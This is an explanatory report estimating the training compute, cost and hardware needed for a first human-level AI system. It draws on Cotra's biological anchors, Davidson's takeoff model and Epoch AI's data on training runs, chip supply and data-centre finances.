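# What a first human-level AI would cost to train and run, and how much hardware it could use

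## The question and the quantities it turns on

Human-level artificial intelligence, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a computer system that can do the intellectual work of a human professional. Its developer pays first for training, the long calculation that creates the system, and then for inference, the calculation the finished system performs whenever it works. Both run on the same kinds of specialised chip, and the supply of those chips limits how many copies of the system can work at once. Estimating the effect of the first such system therefore means working out what it would cost to train, what one copy would cost to run, and how many copies the available chips could support. The effect also depends on who controls the chips and how quickly the developer, or the system itself, could get more.

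Hardware limits how many copies of a large AI model can run at once, even though copying the file costs almost nothing. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), Boaz Barak pointed out that the models of that time already needed dozens of graphics chips just to hold their parameters, and that future ones would need more. If one copy of a human-level system fills a whole data centre, its owner gains the equivalent of one very expensive employee and little else changes at first, but if the same data centre can run a million copies, the owner gains a workforce. Published estimates of the initial number of copies range from about a hundred thousand to hundreds of millions. A hundred million copies, each as productive as an average American worker, would add about three quarters to the US full-time workforce, which was 135 million people in 2024.

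Price matters as well as number. Barak thought that a system costing more than $100 billion to train might never get built, and that one costing $1,000 an hour to use was unlikely to replace human workers at scale.

### What counts as human level

The answers to these questions depend on which system one is pricing. Barak listed four things that people meant by AGI: a program that gets perfect scores on exams and passes for human in conversation; a program that can work as an above-average employee in many industries, if only in remote jobs; AI that replaces or radically changes the work of a large fraction of people; and conscious or superintelligent machines. He dismissed the first as a parlour trick and thought the last too speculative to calculate costs for. The remote employee is the most convenient to price because one can compare it with a human worker's wage and output, and because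 the estimate can leave out robotics.

Tom Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), set a stricter threshold, defining AGI as AI that can "readily" perform 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that a firm could profitably hand the task to AI after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. Davidson's best guess was that training AGI takes 10,000 times more effective compute than training AI that can readily do only 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. Effective compute is the amount of calculation adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that halves the calculation a result requires counts as a doubling of effective compute. Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few one-off successes such as automated driving might account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be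 transforming the economy.

The factor of 10,000 is a judgement, since nobody has measured it. Davidson chose it mainly because AI suits some tasks far better than others. It does well where training data are plentiful and answers are easy to check, and it may struggle for a long time elsewhere. He noted that language models looked likely to solve some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training than others. Part of the evidence for a smaller gap comes from biology, since human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. Davidson objected that this comparison treats intelligence as a single scale and so ignores how much AI's ability varies between tasks.

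Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the general economy, because there is so much code to learn from and because AI researchers know their own work best. A system that did only AI research might be cheaper to train and run than a general one, and it would need far fewer copies to matter. Between thousands and tens of thousands of people drive progress at the frontier, so a hundred thousand copies would outnumber them but add very little to the labour market as a whole.

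Some definitions are of little use for estimating costs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this with adapted human psychological tests in ten areas. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The score leaves out specialised economic know-how, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it does not directly predict automation. A model could score well below 100% and still do a great deal of paid work. The definition also leaves unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs only when someone prompts it, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions. This matters because paying someone to write the prompts and check the results adds to the cost of the work.

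In late 2026 people disagree about whether current systems qualify as AGI. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), replied that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The researchers Musser interviewed that month for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* differed by years on when AGI arrives. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it to the first large language models, while Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 and says continual learning and memory are among the missing pieces, according to Tom's Guide's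 *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

The argument intensified in November, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had worked out with the company's Claude model. Two independent groups declared "full confidence" in its code, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026), but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for a proof, had not yet recognised it when Inc. Russia covered the checks late that month. Elon Musk announced that superintelligence was here. Yann LeCun replied that AI still could not match the driving most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts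 in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks on real work than the benchmarks suggest.

A cost estimate doesn't have to settle most of this. If today's systems already qualify as human-level, their size and running costs are the answer. Those figures are still the closest thing anyone has to a measurement if the systems fall somewhat short.

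### Units, rules of thumb and the master formula

Compute means computing power, or the amount of calculation someone does with it. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount, like litres, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures a rate, like litres per second. Confusing the two for a 100-day training run throws the answer off by a factor of 8.64 million, the number of seconds in the run.

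Chips differ in speed, so forecasters convert them to H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is the processing power of a single Nvidia H100, the standard high-end AI chip of 2024, which performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, counts the world's AI hardware in this unit. H100e measures only processing speed. Dean considers it a strong proxy for both training and running models, but he uses memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, to estimate how many AI research agents a company could run. Memory bandwidth often limits text generation before processing speed does, so two fleets with the same number of H100e may support different numbers of copies of a model.

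Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Dean assumes 40% for training, but it can be much lower for running a model. Barak calculated from peak speed that a dollar of rented chip time in 2022 should buy about a million evaluations of a trillion-parameter model. After looking at reported performance and actual prices, he lowered his estimate to ten thousand, which he still called optimistic.

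Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. They process tokens using their parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token. Chips must still hold all the parameters in memory, so the total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, while the number of active parameters determines how much it calculates for each token.

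Two approximations turn these quantities into compute. For a model with N active parameters and D training tokens:

training compute ≈ 6ND FLOP

compute to produce one token ≈ 2N FLOP

To produce a token, the chips multiply once by each active parameter and add the result to a running sum, so a model with N active parameters needs 2N operations. Training on a token requires the same forward calculation plus a backward one, which finds how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much work, bringing the total to 6N. Both rules ignore the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which becomes significant in long texts. Barak uses about one FLOP per parameter instead of two, which is the figure you get by counting a multiplication and its addition as one operation. Anyone who combines his numbers with other people's has to allow for the difference.

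Developers who make a model larger usually train it on more data too. Barak pointed out that a model 100 times as large, trained on 100 times as much data, costs 10,000 times as much to train but only 100 times as much for each token it produces. Training cost therefore grows much faster than running cost, so a developer who can afford to train a very large model tends to own or rent enough chips to run a great many copies of it.

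The number of copies follows from one division:

copies = available compute ÷ compute per copy

A copy is one stream of work by the model. The compute it needs, in FLOP/s, is 2N multiplied by the number of tokens it processes each second. The number of copies that can run at once is the compute the chips deliver after utilisation, also in FLOP/s, divided by the compute each copy needs. Chips that deliver 10^20 FLOP/s can run a million copies that need 10^14 FLOP/s each. Many copies can share one set of weights on the same chips. The first copy needs memory for the entire model, but each further copy needs only working space for its own text, so the smallest installation that can run one copy is a poor guide to how much hardware the thousandth copy adds.

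A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI output that matches that of one human professional working at normal speed, so the number of workers can differ from the number of copies. A copy that does the same work ten times as fast as a person counts as ten workers, and a copy that runs at human speed but needs ten attempts at every task counts as a tenth of a worker.

### The reference case

The system below is invented for illustration. It gives the later calculations a common set of numbers, which describe no actual model.

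| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | 5×10^27 FLOP |
| Length of the run | 100 days |
| Utilisation in training | 40% |
| Active parameters | 2 trillion |
| Total parameters | 10 trillion |
| Storage | 4 bits per parameter, 5 terabytes in all |
| Chip rental | $2 per H100e-hour |

The final training run produces the released model, and it excludes earlier experiments and failed runs. Its assumed compute, 5×10^27 FLOP, is about 240 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The rental price is also an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

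To finish in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the chips have to deliver 5×10^27 ÷ 8.64×10^6, or about 5.8×10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation each H100e delivers 4×10^14 FLOP/s, so the run needs about 1.45 million H100e. The number needed is inversely proportional to both utilisation and training time. At 20% utilisation the developer would need 2.9 million, and with 200 days instead of 100, about 720,000.

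Under the 6ND rule, this much compute corresponds to about 417 trillion training tokens. The developer would not have to collect that much text, because part of a modern run is practice on material the model generates itself. Once trained, the model uses 2N, or 4×10^12 FLOP, per token. Using total parameters for N would overstate this figure fivefold, making it seem that a given fleet could run only a fifth as many copies.

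The reference case assumes that this training yields a system able to do most remote professional jobs. If it yielded only Davidson's 20% system, then by his estimate training a system to do every cognitive task would take 5×10^31 FLOP with the same algorithms. That would require 14.5 billion H100e running for 100 days, whereas Dean forecast that the whole world would have 100 million at the end of 2027. If parameters and data grew in equal measure, each token would also take 100 times as much compute, so a fleet of any given size would run a hundredth as many copies. No developer could buy enough chips to close that gap, so most of the improvement would have to come from better algorithms.

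## Estimating how much computation training would take

Nobody has measured how much computation it takes to train a human-level system, so forecasters estimate it indirectly. Some make biological estimates of how much computation went into producing a human mind, while others extrapolate from training runs that companies have completed. The biological estimates range from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, and the largest known training run used about 5×10^26.

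### Biological anchors

The best-known biological estimate is Ajeya Cotra's, from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which she wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined in an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her figures are all estimates of how much computation researchers in 2020 would have needed with that year's algorithms, if they had also had two to five years to work out how to use that much computation.

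Cotra put the brain's processing at about 10^15 FLOP/s and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of work a person does in one second, which for a language model means reading about three tokens. From the ratio of calculation to parameters in existing networks, she gave the model about 3×10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training requirement is then a product of three numbers:

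training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points grows as the number of parameters raised to the power of about 0.8. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 follow-up, put the report's median at 22 trillion.

The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is how long the model has to work before there is feedback on how well it did. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word, but might take years when it learns to run a company. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives 10^16 × 32 × 2.2×10^13, or about 7×10^30 FLOP, close to her short-horizon median of 10^31. Her median for a one-year horizon is 10^38 FLOP.

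Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Real training would mix short and long tasks, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of her calculations, 20% of the data goes to the shortest tasks, 20% of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on, which gives an average of 4.4 years. Raising the share to 80% shortens the average to 15 minutes, which cuts the training requirement by a factor of about 150,000.

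Her other three anchors skip some or all of this calculation.

| Anchor | What sets the amount | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's calculation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network on the scale of the brain, feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3×10^33 | 10% |
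| Medium horizon | Network on the scale of the brain, feedback after about 9 hours | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Network on the scale of the brain, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s by a billion seconds to get 10^24 FLOP. She then multiplied by another 1,000, largely because AI models need far more experience than children do. GPT-3 had been trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and DeepMind's AlphaStar had played the video game StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes. She also cut off the low end of the range. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, and she reasoned that if a few thousand times that much computation were enough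 for a transformative system, some company would already have paid for it. This adjustment moved the median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

The evolution anchor multiplies 10^16 seconds by 10^25 FLOP/s. Cotra got that rate by assuming 10^21 creatures alive at any moment, each with about the processing power of a nematode worm. The genome anchor assumes that a model could work with only 750 million parameters. She doubted that researchers could design anything so compact. She also noted that if the anchor held, about $2.25 million should have been enough to build a system that learns complex new skills, such as games, in several subjective minutes, but nobody had built one.

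Cotra's forecast centred on the early 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036, according to reader comments on the *Two-year update*. She had originally pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does. Her main reason for the change was that she now thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, which made smaller models and shorter horizons more plausible.

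DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that training data should grow in direct proportion to parameters, not to parameters raised to the power of 0.8. For a model of fixed size, this raises the computation required. But a commenter on the *Two-year update* argued that animals can't easily get more data, because that would take a longer life, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would otherwise need to be. If so, a much smaller model with more training might do as well, which could lower the requirement.

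### Davidson's requirement

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, used Cotra's distribution of training requirements. His median for AGI is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Dividing that by his gap of 10,000 gives about 10^32 FLOP for the 20% system. His model still reached AGI ten years before Cotra's, with a median date of 2043, because it allowed for more spending, for AI speeding up AI research, and for developers using huge amounts of compute to run the finished system.

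When he tried a requirement of 10^31, the chance of getting from the 20% system to AGI in under a year rose from about 25% to about 40%. If AGI requires little compute, developers reach the 20% system using only a small part of the world's chips, and they can close much of the remaining gap just by using more of them. A low requirement also limits the gap in effective compute between the two systems. If AGI needs only 100 times the effective compute of today's largest run, and today's AI can't yet do 20% of tasks, the gap must be less than 100-fold.

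### The case against biology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, criticized the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the amount of calculation a brain performs is a poor guide to what an unknown algorithm would need, because the two may work in completely different ways. His main historical example was Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated when computers would match the brain and so predicted human-level AI by 2010. Scott Alexander recounts that the hardware arrived two years early, but human-level AI did not follow. Alexander suggests Cotra could reply that Moravec counted the computation needed to run the program but not to train it, which takes vastly more.

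That reply explains one failure but doesn't show that the new estimate is right. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, offered a better defence by arguing that the report can usefully set bounds on the requirement without pinpointing it. Cotra's case for an upper bound is fairly strong. AlphaStar used less computation than evolution did in a single second, yet it played a complicated strategy game far better than any creature of that era could have. She therefore thought it about 90% likely that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough. But a bound of 10^41 is too high to help anyone plan a data centre, and the argument doesn't help to choose between 10^28 and 10^38.

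Yudkowsky also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, partly because he thought researchers would find a new approach if the current one was too slow. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander thinks no such approach has appeared and that progress has mostly come from more computation, as Cotra assumed. He still thinks her date was about twenty years too late.

### Measured training runs

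Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public database of more than 3,000 AI systems with estimates of their training compute. It puts GPT-4 at about 2×10^25 FLOP and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 4×10^25. The Llama figure is easy to check, because Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At peak speed those chips would have performed about 10^26 operations, so they ran at 40% utilisation. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, released later that year, used about 5×10^26.

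Estimates of how fast training computation grows have risen. Epoch AI used 4x a year in 2024 and 4.6x in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and by September 2026 it estimated 5x a year since 2020, with a range of 4x to 6x. Training computation grew by a factor of 25 in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or about 4x a year.

In September 2026 Grok 4 was still the largest run Epoch AI knew of, so it had no higher estimate for any closed flagship model of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra. On a trend of 5x a year, someone should have reached about 3×10^27 by then. Developers may have done so without disclosing it, or the largest runs may have stopped growing so fast. Hardware figures give some support for a slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists growth of about 2.5x a year in the computing power of newly sold AI chips, and the record for a single data centre doubles every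 seven months, or about 3.3x a year. The largest run can grow faster than the chip supply only if its developer uses a larger share of the available chips, runs them for longer, or gets more computation out of each.

### How far training can grow by 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 400 times that used to train Grok 4. If training computation grew 4x a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 2×10^29 FLOP in late 2029.

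| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | Set by delays in the hardware | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, and then chips. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation as Llama 3.1's, but Epoch AI expected three changes to cut the power this would otherwise require by a factor of 24: chips would become four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers would double that efficiency, and runs would last three times as long. The run would then need about 6 gigawatts, compared with 27 megawatts for Llama 3.1. That is more than Epoch AI thought a single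 campus was likely to supply, so the developer would probably have to split the run between sites.

Latency matters because training happens in steps, and each step has to finish before the next begins. Larger models take longer per step and need more steps. Developers can compensate by processing more data per step, but beyond a certain point the extra data adds little to what the model learns.

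These are limits on what is technically possible, but companies may decide not to pay for it. In its 2025 projections, Epoch AI assumed a $200 billion training cluster by 2030 if past trends continued, and a $30 billion one if disappointing results led investors to hold back. In *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI still expected growth to continue through the decade. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

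### What counts as training compute

The 6ND rule fits training in which a model reads text and learns to predict the next token. Developers now add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model must first write each attempt, which takes 2N FLOP per token. If a developer keeps one attempt in ten, each token the model learns from takes 6N FLOP for learning and 20N for writing, including the discarded attempts. The total of 26N is more than four times what the 6ND rule gives.

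People who compile training computation figures have to decide what to include. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The computation an older model used to generate data for a newer one is harder to assign. Counting only the final training run also leaves out a lot of computation, since AI's power use splits roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*.

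A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers can match a larger model that answers at once, so a developer can use less compute in training by using more on every answer. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it came out later and performed better, apparently because OpenAI put more reinforcement learning into a smaller model. Training compute alone is therefore no longer a reliable way to rank models. There is also no single amount of training at which AI becomes human-level, because the amount needed depends on how much compute the owner will pay for each time the system does a task.

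### Algorithmic progress

According to Astral Codex Ten, which cites John Crox's comparison of Davidson's assumptions with later data from Epoch AI, Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts went most wrong on algorithmic progress. They came close on spending and the price of computation, but they assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 3x a year. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, and it grew 10.7x. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700. With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030.

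Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7x a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a system that doesn't exist yet. Alexander argues that she should have assumed faster progress than the study found, because matching AlexNet was already an easy task with little room for improvement, and the hardest tasks have the most.

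Estimates for language models now range from about 3x to about 60x a year, largely because they measure different things. The highest figures measure how quickly the computation needed falls for developers repeating what a leading model has already done, who can learn from its published methods and train on its output. The first developer to reach human level will have no such model to copy, so the lower figures are a better guide to how much computation it would need.

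### The anchors against today's systems

Cotra's anchors are stated in terms of 2020 algorithms, so a recent training run has to be converted before it can be compared with them. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year for five years, Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP corresponds to about 1.2×10^29. That is 12 times the median of the lifetime anchor, yet economic growth has not sped up tenfold, as Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires. The lifetime median therefore looks too low, though she gave this anchor only 5% weight and allowed for a long tail above the median. The short-horizon median is still about 80 times higher than Grok 4's converted figure.

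Astral Codex Ten goes further and treats the short-horizon anchor as ruled out. Alexander cites METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can do take a human. He says existing systems handle most tasks that take people seconds and are approaching those that take a day. But Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback in training, and a model with short waits may still learn to do long tasks, as Cotra herself mentioned. The results are at least as much evidence for her short-horizon anchor as against it, because the systems can do hours of work after far less training computation than her medium-horizon median of 3×10^34.

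The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its compute requirement on data from real AI systems rather than a guess about the brain. Its model uses METR's measurements to estimate the effective compute needed for an automated coder, a system so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Someone still has to judge how long a task the system must manage. Alexander reports that, for AI that could seriously speed up its own development, the group guessed a task length of between a few weeks and a few months.

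### Placing the reference case

The reference run of 5×10^27 FLOP would use 10 times as much computation as Grok 4's training run and a fortieth of what Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030. If the largest training run grows 5x a year, it would reach the reference size around the end of 2026. At 4x a year, it would do so in early 2027. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation it could complete the reference run in about 207 days, so finishing in 100 days would take roughly two such data centres.

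Whether this would be enough for human-level work is much less certain and depends mostly on how far algorithms have improved since 2020.

| Assumed progress per year | Reference run in 2020 terms, after six years (FLOP) | Position among Cotra's medians |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (Cotra and Davidson) | 2.4×10^28 | Just above lifetime |
| 1.7x (AlexNet study) | 1.2×10^29 | Between lifetime and short horizon |
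| 3x (Epoch AI) | 3.6×10^30 | A third of short horizon |
| 60x (highest estimate) | 2.3×10^38 | Above long horizon |

The bottom row extends a rate for copying existing models across six years of new ones, so it is only an outer limit. At 3x a year, the reference run falls well short of the 10^32 that Davidson's median implies for a system able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, and is about 270,000 times too small for AGI by his estimate. If his figure is right, the reference system would probably fail at most professional work. If we instead assume that it succeeds, the requirement is close to Cotra's short-horizon anchor. The performance of current systems makes that anchor the most plausible of her six, but no completed run has tested it.

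## Estimating what the training would cost

"The cost of training" can mean four different sums. The amortised cost is the value the chips lose during the final training run, usually with the electricity added. The rental cost is what a cloud company would charge for the same chips for the same time. The purchase price covers the whole cluster, which the owner can keep using after the run. The programme cost covers all the research behind the model, including experiments, failed runs and salaries. For the reference case, these sums range from about $4 billion to about $70 billion, so a quoted cost means little unless the reader knows which sum it is.

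### Costs up to 2023

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the amortised cost of 41 models released up to the end of 2023. Each had been among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They worked out what the chips, servers and networking had cost, and then assumed that hardware loses value because newer chips do more for the same money. At the rate of improvement they used, a chip is worth 72% of its purchase price after a year. The hardware cost of a run is then the value lost during the hours it uses:

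hardware cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the annual rate at which the chip initially loses value. Electricity is a separate item, calculated from the chips' power use, the cooling overhead and the price per kilowatt-hour.

By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. On average, chips made up 44% of the total, the rest of the server 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. The amortised cost of the largest models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. When Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, the estimated growth rate rose to about 3x a year. Google did not sell TPUs in those years, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what the chips would have cost.

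The same runs cost about twice as much on average when priced at cloud rental rates, and that cost grew 2.5x a year. Cottier and colleagues expected rental prices to overstate what large developers pay, because these companies usually own their chips or negotiate private rates. They considered rental prices good enough for measuring growth but less reliable for estimating the cost of any one model.

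The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the amortised cost of the training run. The purchase price is how much money a developer needs before it can start, while the amortised cost is more useful for judging whether a model can pay for itself.

Cottier and colleagues also studied the full cost of developing four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They estimated pay from the number of contributors listed for each model, the fraction of their time they probably spent on it, and typical salaries and share grants at AI companies. Staff accounted for between 29% and 49% of the total cost. Without the share grants, they accounted for at most a third. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff percentage, but Google had listed 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little, so that estimate may be too high. Energy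 accounted for at most 7% of the total for any model.

The staff share changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. Cottier and colleagues warned against projecting the staff share forward from so few models. Their estimates exclude the data centre building, the purchase of training data and interest on loans.

### The reference run

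The reference run uses about 1.45 million H100e for 100 days (2,400 hours), or about 3.5 billion H100e-hours. At $2 per H100e-hour, renting the hardware would cost about $7 billion. Buying the cluster at an assumed $25,000 to $40,000 per H100e would cost $36 billion to $58 billion.

The cluster would lose 8.8% of its value during the run, or $3.2 billion to $5.1 billion, according to Cottier and colleagues' formula. Electricity would add about $0.5 billion if the chips drew as much power as those that trained Llama 3.1. This assumes 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price in Epoch AI's cost model of an American data centre.

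| Sum | Reference case | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost, with energy | $3.7–5.6 billion | A chip loses 28% of its value in a year |
| Rental cost | $7 billion | $2 per H100e-hour |
| Purchase price | $36–58 billion | $25,000–40,000 per H100e |
| Programme cost, compute only | $70 billion | The final run is a tenth of research compute |

All four figures assume 40% utilisation, which may be too high for a modern run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed 15% to 35% when a model learns from existing text, and much less for reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference. Those figures are for the H800 chip, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections, so an American developer would probably get slightly higher utilisation. But if half of the reference run's calculation were reinforcement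 learning at 10% utilisation, the run would need 8.7 billion H100e-hours and cost about $17 billion to rent.

### Current prices

Denain and Wu assumed a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for spending in 2024 and 2025, so $2 is a reasonable figure for someone who books well ahead. Across that range, the reference run would cost between $5.2 billion and $10.4 billion. Developers who need chips at short notice pay more. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026, when demand exceeded what it had booked, and said this cost significantly more than its long-term agreements.

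Owning chips is much cheaper than renting them. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Spreading the upfront cost over the life of the equipment and adding a return for investors brings the total to about $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes the site uses Nvidia GB200 systems. A rack of 72 GB200 chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts and has the processing power of about 180 H100s, so a gigawatt of them holds about 1.4 million H100e. The owner therefore pays about 70 cents per H100e-hour, roughly a third of the rent in the reference case. A cloud company's rent also has to cover its profit and the hours when its chips are idle.

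The 70-cent estimate depends heavily on how long the computing equipment stays useful. If it lasts only three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion, or $1.07 per H100e-hour. If it lasts seven years, the cost falls to $7 billion, or 58 cents per H100e-hour. A developer that expects to replace its chips quickly therefore has less reason to own them.

That gigawatt holds almost as many H100e as the reference run needs, so at current prices the whole site, including buildings and power connections, would cost about $40 billion. Epoch AI's survey of the largest data centres gives a slightly higher cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If those servers are as efficient as GB200s, the hardware costs about $22,000 per H100e, a little below the range assumed for the reference case. The lower end of the $36–58 billion range is therefore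 more realistic for a developer buying new chips in 2026, and it roughly covers the buildings too.

### The final run and the research behind it

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to small-scale experiments, generating training data, basic research and models it never released. Denain and Wu's 2026 comparison added two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong that January.

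Neither company published the cost of its final runs. Denain and Wu estimated how much computation went into each released model and converted it to dollars using assumed utilisation and rental prices. They matched each period of spending to the models released a quarter later, because a developer pays for training months before the release.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
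|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu caution that they have only three data points, each with wide error bars. About 40% of the MiniMax estimate comes from one model, Hailuo 02, whose training might have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The shares also measure spending, and experiments probably account for less of the calculation than of the spending because they involve more failed jobs and idle time than a final run does.

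Still, the final run was a minority of spending at all three companies, which differ greatly in size and business. Cottier and colleagues had assumed a much larger share. They put the compute for developing a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, which makes the final run at least a quarter of the total. Part of the difference is that their multiple covers the work on one model, while the company totals also include basic research and abandoned projects.

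In the reference case, the final run costs $7 billion. If that is a tenth of spending on research compute, the whole programme costs $70 billion. It costs $31 billion with MiniMax's share and $28 billion with the top of Cottier and colleagues' range. Experiments may not grow in proportion to the final run, and what a company learns from them can be used in several later models. The $70 billion is best read as what a company would spend on all its research compute if it kept OpenAI's 2024 proportions.

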